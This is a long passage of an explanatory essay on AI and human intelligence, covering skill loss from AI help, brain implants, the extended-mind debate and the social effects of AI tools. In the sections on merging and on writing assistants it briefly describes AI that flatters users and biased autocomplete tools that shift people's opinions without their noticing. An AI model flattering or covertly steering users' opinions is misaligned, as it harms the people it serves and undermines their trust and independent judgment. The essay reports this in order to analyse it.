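The Go players had to find their own moves in every game. Afterwards a program could show them which moves were bad, and they had to play the next tournament without it. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could skip working out answers themselves, so they had little work of their own to get feedback on. They had to work alone in the exam, but that practice came too late to help.

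Within the same study, people who gain from AI do seem to use it differently from those who lose. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations with ChatGPT and found that 61% of those who used it worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work. The students who had it do the work handed in much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. That group was probably only about seven students, though, and they chose to use ChatGPT that way. Students who ask for explanations may care more about the subject, and would have learned more even without AI.

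Experiments that steer a randomly chosen group towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, students steered towards doing more of the thinking scored higher afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of these required students to take notes, and another gave them a structured sequence of prompts. In the fifth experiment, students whose AI tutor offered step-by-step help learned no more than those using ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on how to use AI for learning stopped some students pasting in questions but did not raise their exam scores. Telling people to use AI well may not be enough if getting the answer is still easier.

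Study time is also part of the explanation. Suppose AI explanations let a student learn 20% more per hour, but she studies for 27% less time, the drop that Rismanchian and colleagues found in the time college students spent on word problems. She then learns about 12% less overall. This could explain why laboratory trials, where everyone studies for about the same time, show gains while everyday data show losses. If so, a better AI tutor might not help students who use it mainly to finish sooner.

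There is less direct evidence on the effect of feedback. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey gave plenty of feedback and required more effort, but its students did no better on the exam than those with a textbook. During practice, they had got more than twice as many marks as the control group, so even hints may have made the practice too easy. Nobody has yet run a large experiment that varies effort, feedback and unaided practice separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

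### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. A calculator is cheap and practically never wrong, and a person can decide what to divide by what without being able to do the division quickly. If AI becomes as dependable, the time it saves may be worth the loss of a skill.

The usual objection to relying on AI, that it may suffer outages, is often weak. In the invented example of South hospital, the doctor found 80 tumours in 100 with the software, but the number she found without it fell from 70 to 62. If the software is down 1% of the time, then out of 10,000 tumours she finds 990 more while it works and 8 fewer during outages than if the hospital had never bought it, so the hospital should clearly keep it. Outages matter much more when one failure is a catastrophe, or when everybody loses the tool at once.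 Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to use autopilot less, so that they can still fly safely when it fails.

Being able to check the AI's work is a better reason to keep a skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who learned with AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all of which they would need to notice bad code from an AI. Anthropic, where the researchers carried out the trial, says one reason to study skills is that people will have to catch errors when AI does high-stakes work. Someone who has lost these abilities would still notice an outage but might miss the AI's errors.

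This argument has limits too, since skill at checking is useful only where the AI still makes mistakes that a capable person could spot and a program could not. There is also no direct evidence yet that using AI makes people worse at checking it in the long run. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that none of the existing experiments can replace a test of how well people check AI output after a delay.

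Training new experts is the hardest case for the calculator argument. A lawyer with twenty years' experience can stop drafting routine contracts and still recognise a bad one, but she learned that skill partly by drafting them. If AI does that work, her junior colleague may never learn it. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's draft was better than their own.

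Each firm also has an incentive to make this worse. It benefits immediately when its juniors work faster with AI, but the shortage of seniors comes ten years later and may be another firm's problem. The firm can't easily tell which juniors are learning, because programmers can hand in the same code whether they use AI to practise more or to avoid practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds letting through people who had used AI to practise and keeping out those who had used it instead of practising. Employers who want experts in ten years may need to set similar tests and give juniors time to do work that AI could finish sooner.

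## Would joining brain and computer directly make a difference?

Connecting the brain directly to a computer already makes a difference for some people who cannot move or speak. Healthy people would probably gain little from any implant now expected, because they can already exchange information with a computer through their eyes, hands and voices nearly as fast as they seem able to use it.

People control all the tools discussed so far with their hands or voice, and receive information from them through the senses. A brain-computer interface connects the brain directly to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Some of the people who build these devices hope to go well beyond restoring lost abilities and merge people with AI, so that humans can keep up with superintelligence.

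### The case for merging

The best-known advocate of direct brain-computer links is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. The writer Tim Urban explained Musk's reasoning in a 2017 post on the blog Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Urban argues that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg, because the phone extends their memory and knowledge, and it hardly matters whether the extension is inside or outside the skull. But the connection is slow, since a person has to put an idea into words and then type them with two thumbs. Urban therefore calls us "primitive, low-bandwidth cyborgs", bandwidth being the amount of information a link can carry each second. He imagines a "wizard hat", an interface for the whole brain that would pass thoughts straight to a computer or to another person.

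Musk argued that with a fast enough link, an AI would feel like another layer of the brain rather than something separate that a person consults, just as the parts of the brain that produce emotions and the parts that reason already feel like a single self. He meant this partly as a safety plan. According to a critical summary on the blog The Question Concerning Technology (2017), he thought that nobody could prevent superintelligent AI, and that people who didn't merge with it could at best hope to be treated like pets. He reasoned that if millions of people each had an AI as part of themselves, its aims would be theirs, and no single system would hold all the power. Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might be using such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

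Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*. Merge aims to build a much faster link than today's, without brain surgery. It was still in an early research phase when it announced the funding in January 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reported.

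### Bostrom's objections

Nick Bostrom had already argued against connecting brains directly to computers in *Superintelligence* in 2014, although he took other ways of enhancing people seriously. His first objection was that surgically implanted electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and mental decline, and can move out of place. The most successful brain implants of the time treated Parkinson's disease by sending a current into the brain, and could get someone who was almost unable to move walking again within moments. But Bostrom cited a study in which patients with these implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of attention, verbal fluency and verbal memory. A severely disabled person may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify it.

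Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. 江流川 (2026) reports in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that some threads pulled back in an earlier trial, leaving fewer working channels. The company recovered some of the lost performance by changing its software.

Bostrom also thought that enhancement would be much harder than therapy. An implant for a paralysed person has to replace a connection that no longer works, and even a slow replacement is worth having. In a healthy person the connection works, so the implant has to work better. Bostrom's example was an implant that picks up silent speech, which would give a healthy user roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software already provide.

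The eye already does much of what an implant that sends information into the brain would do. Bostrom put the retina's capacity at nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting its signals. A computer can show on a screen almost anything it could send to an implant. Even if an implant delivered more information than the eye, the person would not think or learn any faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret the information, which make up most of the brain, also improved. A real upgrade would therefore need what Bostrom called a "whole brain prosthesis", which would amount to a human-level AI and could run just as well on a computer outside the body.

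Bostrom doubted that an implant could get round this by delivering finished knowledge, such as French or how to play the piano, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas and there is no common format. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, makes a related point about physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on her fingers, muscles and hearing as well as her cortex, and on thousands of small learned corrections. Her pattern of brain activity would be useful to someone else only if it happened to suit that person's hands, muscles and habits. Jiang thinks that stimulating the brain might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether facts would be easier to transfer than skills.

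### Ten bits per second

Bostrom's argument about the eye concerns information entering the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, act and think at only about 10 bits per second, which is a reason to doubt that a faster link would help much in either direction.

Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. (After a *q*, the *u* tells the reader almost nothing.) With five characters to a word, the typist's rate is

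2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

If slow fingers were the problem, people should be much faster at tasks that don't need them. Zheng and Meister tested this with records from blindfold speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record-breaking solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them took in about 5 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who studied for a century without sleep would take in less than four gigabytes.

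Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, ten times Bostrom's figure for the retina. Nobody knows why the brain uses so little of this. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is very rough. The typist's method gives 13 bits per second for speech at 160 words a minute, but the same paper also lists a study of 17 languages that put speech at 39. Much of the difference depends on how far each method allows for the predictability of language. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle for the implant company Paradromics, puts the limit on behaviour and perception at less than 50 bits per second. That is up to five times as high,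 but still a tiny fraction of what the eye can carry.

A more basic criticism is that the estimate covers only the choices that affect the result of a task. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble (Zimmer, 2024, New York Times). Counting those signals would give a far higher rate. The difference matters for controlling a robotic body, but much less for asking an AI a question.

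People may also think faster than they can express their thoughts. Jiang points out that the measurements can't rule out people forming plans or meanings faster than this, because they come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way. The cube and memory records are evidence against it, because people took in information no faster when they didn't have to act on it at once. But memorising a cube may be a poor guide to how fast someone has ideas.

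Musk's complaint was mainly about output, so he could accept Bostrom's point about the eye. Zheng and Meister's figures partly support his complaint. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, but even an expert types at only 10. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3. But she can reach 13 by talking, which requires only a microphone.

Faster output also saves only the time a person spends giving instructions. Suppose she works with an AI for an hour, typing for six minutes and spending the rest reading, thinking and waiting. An instant link would let her finish in 54 minutes, about 11% faster. Dictating at four times her typing speed would save four and a half of those six minutes without surgery.

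### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink's first product lets people with paralysis control a computer by intending to move. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company had 21 people in its trials in January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), relying on a social-media post, puts the number at 26 in June. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second in controlling a cursor. Tesla North gives the normal rate for using a mouse as 8 to 10, so his cursor control was already close to normal.

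Speech implants record from the brain area that controls the mouth and throat while a person tries to talk. Software identifies the sounds the person is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words. The best evidence that this works in daily life comes from a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. In a 2026 Nature Medicine paper, summarised by Nature Asia, Nicholas Card and colleagues followed his use of an implant at home for almost two years. He used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. At least 92% of the sentences were mostly correct or better, and in structured tests more than 99% of the words were right. 江流川 notes that researchers at first had to be there to start the system, but his family learned to do it, and he has kept working full time.

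Neuralink announced on 28 October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached a higher speed, 75 words per minute, in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, traces the figures to the company's own post and adds that the head of the study had presented data at a medical meeting. Neuralink had not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what kind of test it used. It's unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak, and whether the participant was speaking freely or reading set sentences. The study plans to include about six people, and mainly measures whether the device or the surgery harms them within a year.

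The table compares these results with those of other implants and with healthy people. The last column uses Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character and ignores errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 5 |
| Speech implant, UCSF, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 2 |
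| Speech implant at home, 2026 | 56 | under 1% in structured tests | 5 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6 |
| Expert typist | 120 | | 10 |
| Comfortable speech | 160 | | 13 |

Speeds have hardly changed since 2023, but accuracy has improved much more. The UCSF system also had an easier task, with a vocabulary of only about a thousand words. If errors fall at random, an error rate of 23.8% puts at least one error in 93% of ten-word sentences, while a rate of 5.8% does so in 45%. For the typing implant described in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), the figure would be only 15%. Its two users tried to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard, and the device needed as few as 30 sentences to learn their signals. For a patient, some errors matter far more than others. 江流川 gives the examples of reporting chest pain or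 refusing a treatment, and warns that the language model may turn a garbled sentence into a fluent one that the person did not mean.

For someone who cannot speak, 56 words per minute is a huge gain. In September 2026 Paradromics (2026) announced that a woman with motor neurone disease had used its implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. For a healthy person, any of these implants would be slower and more expensive than speaking into a microphone.

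No company has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more able, and none of these studies tried to. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists trials for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one for people with severe vision impairment. At least one healthy man has had electrodes put in his brain for research. MIT Technology Review reported in 2015 that the neurologist Phil Kennedy had a surgeon in Belize implant them the year before so that he could record his own speech signals, and that he temporarily lost the ability to talk. He collected data for his research but gained no new ability.

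### Would merging make AI safer?

Musk's safety plan depends on the AI's goals matching the person's, and a fast link would not make them match. A model that had learned to flatter would flatter just as much through an implant as through a screen. The link would not help people notice mistakes either. A doctor who can't tell whether the software is right about a scan would be no better able to tell if it sent its findings straight to her visual cortex.

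A fast link might help with alignment in another way, by letting an AI use people's brain activity, as well as their words, to learn what they want. Jiang's analysis suggests that this would be difficult. A better implant picks up more of what a person intends, but also more of what she doesn't, such as a word she considered and rejected or a movement she prepared and then cancelled. Speech implants already have to distinguish the words someone is trying to say from those she is only reading or imagining. Jiang argues that a signal becomes a person's own statement only once she has selected and confirmed it. Confirming takes attention, so how fast she can tell the AI what she wants would again depend on how fast she can decide.

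An AI that could act thousands of times a second would have to wait for a person who can make only a few choices in that time. A company or army competing with others would have a strong reason to leave the person out, however good the connection between brain and computer was.

Merging also carries a danger, because a device that writes to the brain can change what a person feels or wants. Today's speech implants mostly avoid this danger because they only read from the brain. In 2004, the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with an implant for Parkinson's disease. He could move when it was on, but he became manic and ran up large debts, and when it was off he was clear-headed but confined to bed. His doctors doubted his judgment while the device was on, so they asked him to choose while it was off. He chose to keep it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

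Nobody was trying to manipulate this man. A company that could write to its customers' brains might have reason to manipulate them, and so might a hacker, a government or a misaligned AI. People can't look away from a signal inside their heads as they can from a screen, and they may not know that it came from outside. Musk hopes the AI will feel like part of oneself, but that seems to be a risk as well as a benefit. Most people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments accepted wrong answers that they could see came from a machine. They would have even less reason to question an answer that felt like their own idea.

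### Can a tool be part of a mind without surgery?

Altman wrote in his essay that people might merge with machines simply by becoming close friends with a chatbot, without electrodes. Some philosophers go further and argue that ordinary tools can already be part of a person's mind.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the standard argument that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. They imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes anything he needs to remember. He looks up the address and sets off too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled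 it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notebook does the same job as her memory.

Otto always has his notebook with him and can easily find what he needs in it. He trusts its entries without checking them, and they are there because he once accepted them and wrote them down. A library doesn't meet all these conditions for everyone, so the same reasoning doesn't make it part of everyone's mind.

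A language model on a phone meets some of these conditions, since it is nearly always available and easy to use, and many people trust it more than they should. But most of its answers are new to the person who asks. If Otto asked a model where the museum was, we would more naturally say that he found out than that he already knew. A model that searches his own notes for him is much more like the notebook.

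The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, on this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because a mathematician is using it. A thermostat's metal strip expands as the room warms, and the strip and the room constantly affect each other, but nobody concludes that the room is part of the strip. Clark replied that neither a pencil nor a single brain cell thinks, but either can be part of a mind if it does the right job in a larger system that thinks.

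The reply works better for Otto's notebook than for a language model. The notebook's contents only become useful when Otto reads them. A model can plan the whole visit without him, so it looks more like a separate assistant than a part of his mind.

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that worries about AI making us stupid resemble Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. His evidence includes the Go players who became more inventive after superhuman programs appeared. He doesn't think every such combination is good, and he says people will need "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of judging which tools to trust and when.

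If Clark is right about the mind, stealing Otto's notebook is closer to injuring him than to taking his property, and testing him without it is unfair. Testing a doctor without software she has used for years would also be unfair, and a low score would be weaker evidence about her ability. But being part of her mind would not make the software more accurate. Otto controls his notebook, whereas the company that runs a language model can change it overnight. If the model had become part of someone's mind, the company could change part of that person's mind too.

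### Who would the merged person be?

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that merging a brain with a computer could end the person it was meant to improve. In *Artificial You* (2019), she points out that anyone deciding whether to merge needs to know what makes someone the same person over time, and that philosophers disagree about this.

Suppose that a person survives as long as her living brain does. If surgeons gradually replace it with chips, she dies at some point along the way, even if the result has her memories and insists that it is her. Suppose instead that her survival depends on the pattern of her memories and ways of thinking. A large enough enhancement changes that pattern, and nobody can say how much change she would survive. On either view, someone who pays for an upgrade might not survive it. We also don't know whether chips can support consciousness, so the result may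 not be conscious.

One reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A fifty-year-old is very different from the five-year-old she once was, yet few people think that the child died. A slow merger might be no worse than growing up. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether a person's memories, intentions and character continue in someone, not whether that later person is strictly the same one. If he is right, a gradual merger is less frightening, unless the enhancement replaces the person's character or ends her consciousness.

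Today's speech implants raise none of these problems, because they leave nearly all of the brain as it was. The problems grow with the size of the upgrade. If Bostrom is right that a large gain in intelligence would require improving most of the brain, a person would be least likely to survive the implants that added most to her intelligence.

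## What could amplified intelligence do for society, and what harm?

Amplified intelligence could speed up discovery, prevent mistakes and improve institutions, and much of the benefit would go to people other than the user. It could also make people's ideas more alike, shift their opinions without their noticing, give power to whoever owns the tools, and help people who mean harm. Experiments support the first two concerns, but the concerns about power and misuse rest more on argument.

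### Benefits to other people

Economists call a good positional when its value depends on other people not having it, like a place at the front of a queue. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) argue in *Cognitive Enhancement* that intelligence is more than a positional good, because a good memory or a creative mind is worth having even if everyone else has one too. Someone who thinks better may also solve problems for other people. If intelligence were purely positional, making everyone more intelligent would be a waste of money. But some uses of AI are positional. An applicant who writes a better cover letter with AI loses the advantage once the other applicants do the same.

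Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. They also cite economic models in which losing even a few points to lead in drinking water has significant costs, and they expect a small gain to have benefits of about the same size. Bostrom and Roache (2009) add in *Smart Policy* that people with higher cognitive ability have fewer accidents and cooperate more in experiments where each player could profit by betraying the other.

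Most of this evidence is correlational, and some of the extra income may come from beating other people to good jobs. The evidence also concerns abilities that people always have with them. An AI that helps someone fill in a tax form does not make them less likely to fall off a ladder. The comparison with IQ therefore works best where AI improves abilities that people keep when they aren't using it, or where they have AI at hand when they would otherwise make a mistake.

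In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved thinking by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single person. But he calculated that if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as if it had gained 100,000 scientists, more than an Einstein could contribute. This assumes that better thinking turns directly into more progress. In practice, other things can hold research back, and the technical workers METR surveyed reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

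### Many people slightly better, or a few much better

Some benefits depend on many people becoming slightly more capable. Nurses misread labels and voters misunderstand proposals in thousands of places at once, so one brilliant person can't prevent all these mistakes. Other benefits depend on only a few people becoming much more capable, because someone only has to discover a drug or prove a theorem once.

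A small improvement for everyone could bring both kinds of benefit. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If everyone gained three points, the number of people below 70 would fall by 39%, and the number above 145 would rise by 89%. Bostrom and Sandberg expect a small upward shift to prevent many learning problems and to affect technology and culture through the highest scorers.

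That calculation assumes that everyone gains equally, but AI often helps weaker performers more. A tool that only brings weak performers up to the average would prevent many errors but produce few extra discoveries. By contrast, the AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 can produce a discovery with very few people involved, though a proof helps others only if they can use the result.

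### An AI mediator for group discussions

Institutions can also help people think better together. Bostrom and Roache count peer-reviewed journals and the convention against personal attacks in arguments as forms of cognitive enhancement. AI might add to these by helping groups that disagree.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built a language model called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and trained it on people's ratings to write statements that a group would approve of. Small groups in the United Kingdom used it to discuss divisive issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. The members gave the model their opinions, and it drafted statements for the whole group to endorse. It then revised the drafts in response to the members' criticisms.

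In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the AI mediator, but not after simply sharing their opinions. The AI's statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place rather than reflecting only the majority's view.

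*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. People who argue face to face may come to trust each other, and a well-written statement is a poor substitute for that trust. A group can also agree and be wrong. Training a model on approval can reward statements that are vague, or popular but false, and the preference ratings can't show whether the groups reached better decisions. The mediator also writes the statements everyone reacts to, so a biased mediator could sway the whole group.

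### Do people who use the same AI think alike?

The 10 million scientists taking Bostrom's drug would still think differently from one another, whereas people who ask a language model for ideas are all consulting much the same source.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. "Usefulness" in the table covers how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a published book. To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used a program to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared that list with the average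 for the other stories in its group.

| Compared with stories written without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | 0.9 points higher | 0.7 points higher |

The increase in similarity equals about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most from the AI, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using AI, but readers get a less varied choice of stories.

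Later work mostly confirms that AI's ideas make people's work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled only six experiments, with 1,017 participants, and found that people with AI produced much less varied ideas than people without it (g = −0.86). In the most extreme case in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), only 6% of the toy ideas people developed with ChatGPT were unique, while all the ideas from people without it were. The review also describes a study in which 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games played better but converged on similar openings. Professional Go players, by contrast, made more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. Both can happen at once, because players can all abandon the old moves for the same new ones.

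Sameness matters most when a group relies on its members making different mistakes. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 52% chance of being right about which of two policies is better. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all follow the same AI, which is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes much more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. Real voters' errors aren't independent, because they share newspapers and prejudices, so the AI might still improve the result.

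Sameness can also lower the quality of a group's best ideas. The best of 100 independent ideas is on average almost one standard deviation better than the best of ten. If people's ideas overlapped so much that 100 amounted to only ten different ones, AI would have to raise average quality by that much to make up for the loss.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for products for students costing under $50 with ideas from people. GPT-4's ideas were less varied but seven times as likely to be among the best 10%, based on whether customers said they would buy the product. Newer models gave more varied ideas, and combining models from several companies or telling a model to take on different personas brought variety almost up to the human level. So a company that wants varied ideas can get much of that variety back,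 though an individual writer has little reason to make the effort.

The effect also depends on what people ask the AI to do. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers invented metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed about as varied as without AI when people thought of their own and AI only helped to explain them. In that second case, the explanations became more alike. Readers gave higher creativity ratings to the writers who had taken AI's ideas, so writers who want good ratings have a reason to let AI supply the ideas, even though this makes the metaphors more alike.

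Rewarding originality can make AI-assisted writing more varied. In two experiments with 600 people in total, Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid some AI users bonuses for originality and others for technical quality. Those paid for originality copied less of the AI's text and wrote more varied product pitches, but their pitches were of modestly lower quality. A smaller experiment with short stories had similar but inconclusive results. Even with the reward, people using AI wrote less varied work than people writing alone. Experience with AI didn't help, because more experienced users relied more on the AI's suggestions.

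### A narrower science?

Sameness could do lasting damage in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers and led to 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists.

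The 4.63% comes from comparing batches of AI papers with batches of other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Most of the AI in the study was older software that finds patterns in data, which scientists use where data is plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major reason for the narrowing. If so, collecting data in neglected fields might help more than discouraging AI.

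AI systems can also vary their methods when they do research themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on it 20 times. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

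### Writing assistants that change opinions

An assistant can also push many people's opinions in the same direction. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about issues including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, using an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards had moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, which occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

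Most participants were unaware of the bias. Warning people about it, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. An earlier experiment by members of the same team had a similar result. One of them, Mor Naaman, told AIhub in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing feels to the writer like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid", not like persuasion. The concern that a brain implant might plant ideas that feel like one's own therefore applies to autocomplete too.

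In these experiments, researchers slanted the assistants on purpose and measured opinions soon afterwards, so the results don't show how biased ordinary assistants are or how long the effect lasts. Newspapers have slants too, and people still disagree about politics. If several assistants leaned in different directions, some of their effects might cancel out. Outsiders can also test an assistant for bias by asking it about thousands of topics, which is harder to do with a human adviser.

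But readers usually know which side a newspaper is on, and newspapers rarely help them write emails. A popular assistant could also affect an election even if it changed few minds. If 40% of voters used the same one and it moved one in 20 of them from one candidate to the other, 2% of all voters would switch and the gap between the candidates would change by four percentage points. Since warnings failed, regular independent testing is probably the better protection. The tests need repeating because a company can change its model at any time.

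### Who owns the amplifier?

Bostrom and Sandberg say that enhancement's effect on inequality depends partly on whether it is expensive, like a good school, or cheap, like caffeine. They also distinguish the gap between rich and poor from the gap between more and less able people. A cheap tool that mainly helps the less able would narrow the gap in ability. Doshi and Hauser saw this on a small scale when the least creative writers' stories caught up with those of the most creative.

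Cheap AI could also narrow gaps in power. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains more from a good legal assistant than a landlord who already has one. But if the landlord can pay for a much better assistant, or for a thousand copies working on the case at once, the tenant may end up further behind.

Hao and colleagues found that young scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier on average than those who didn't. That may be because talented or well-funded scientists were more likely to use AI, but AI users still published more and had more impact when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers. If AI does give an advantage, people without access to it fall behind even if their own work doesn't get worse.

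Competition can also make a voluntary tool hard to refuse. Bostrom and Sandberg compare enhancement to literacy, which nobody now regards as optional, although learning to read changes the brain. Similarly, an employee who doesn't want to use AI may find that every job requires it. But nobody can take back a person's ability to read, whereas a company can raise the price of an AI model, change it or withdraw it. The more people need the model to earn a living, the more power the company has over them.

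The owner can also keep the strongest amplifier for itself. Anthropic used an internal model for its work on 3-SAT, and METR's estimates suggest that AI is helping the company improve its models faster. Such a company could pull ahead of everyone who only rents its products. The enhanced elite that Vernor Vinge feared could be a company, not only a few individuals.

The usual remedy for unequal access is a subsidy. Bostrom and Roache argue that the social benefits of enhancement could be large enough to justify paying for poor people to have it, just as the state pays for schools. A subsidy would help the tenant, but it would also bring the model's owner more customers and do nothing to limit the owner's power. Limiting that power requires competing suppliers, models that people can run on their own computers, and laws that restrict what an owner may do. Each of these has drawbacks, and once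 anyone can run a powerful model, it is hard to stop people from misusing it.

### People who mean harm

Bostrom and Sandberg admit that even education can produce fanatics and "cynical manipulators" as well as doctors. Amplifying intelligence carries the same risk, because the three-point rise in IQ that nearly doubles the number of people above 145 also nearly doubles the number of those people who would use their ability to do harm.

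Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one in a million wants to cause a disaster and one in a thousand has the skill to do it. If the two are unrelated, only about one such country in ten would have anyone with both. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 20, each country would have five such people on average. The number of skilled people who don't want to cause a disaster would grow by the same factor, from about 100,000 to about five million, and some of them could work on preventing one.

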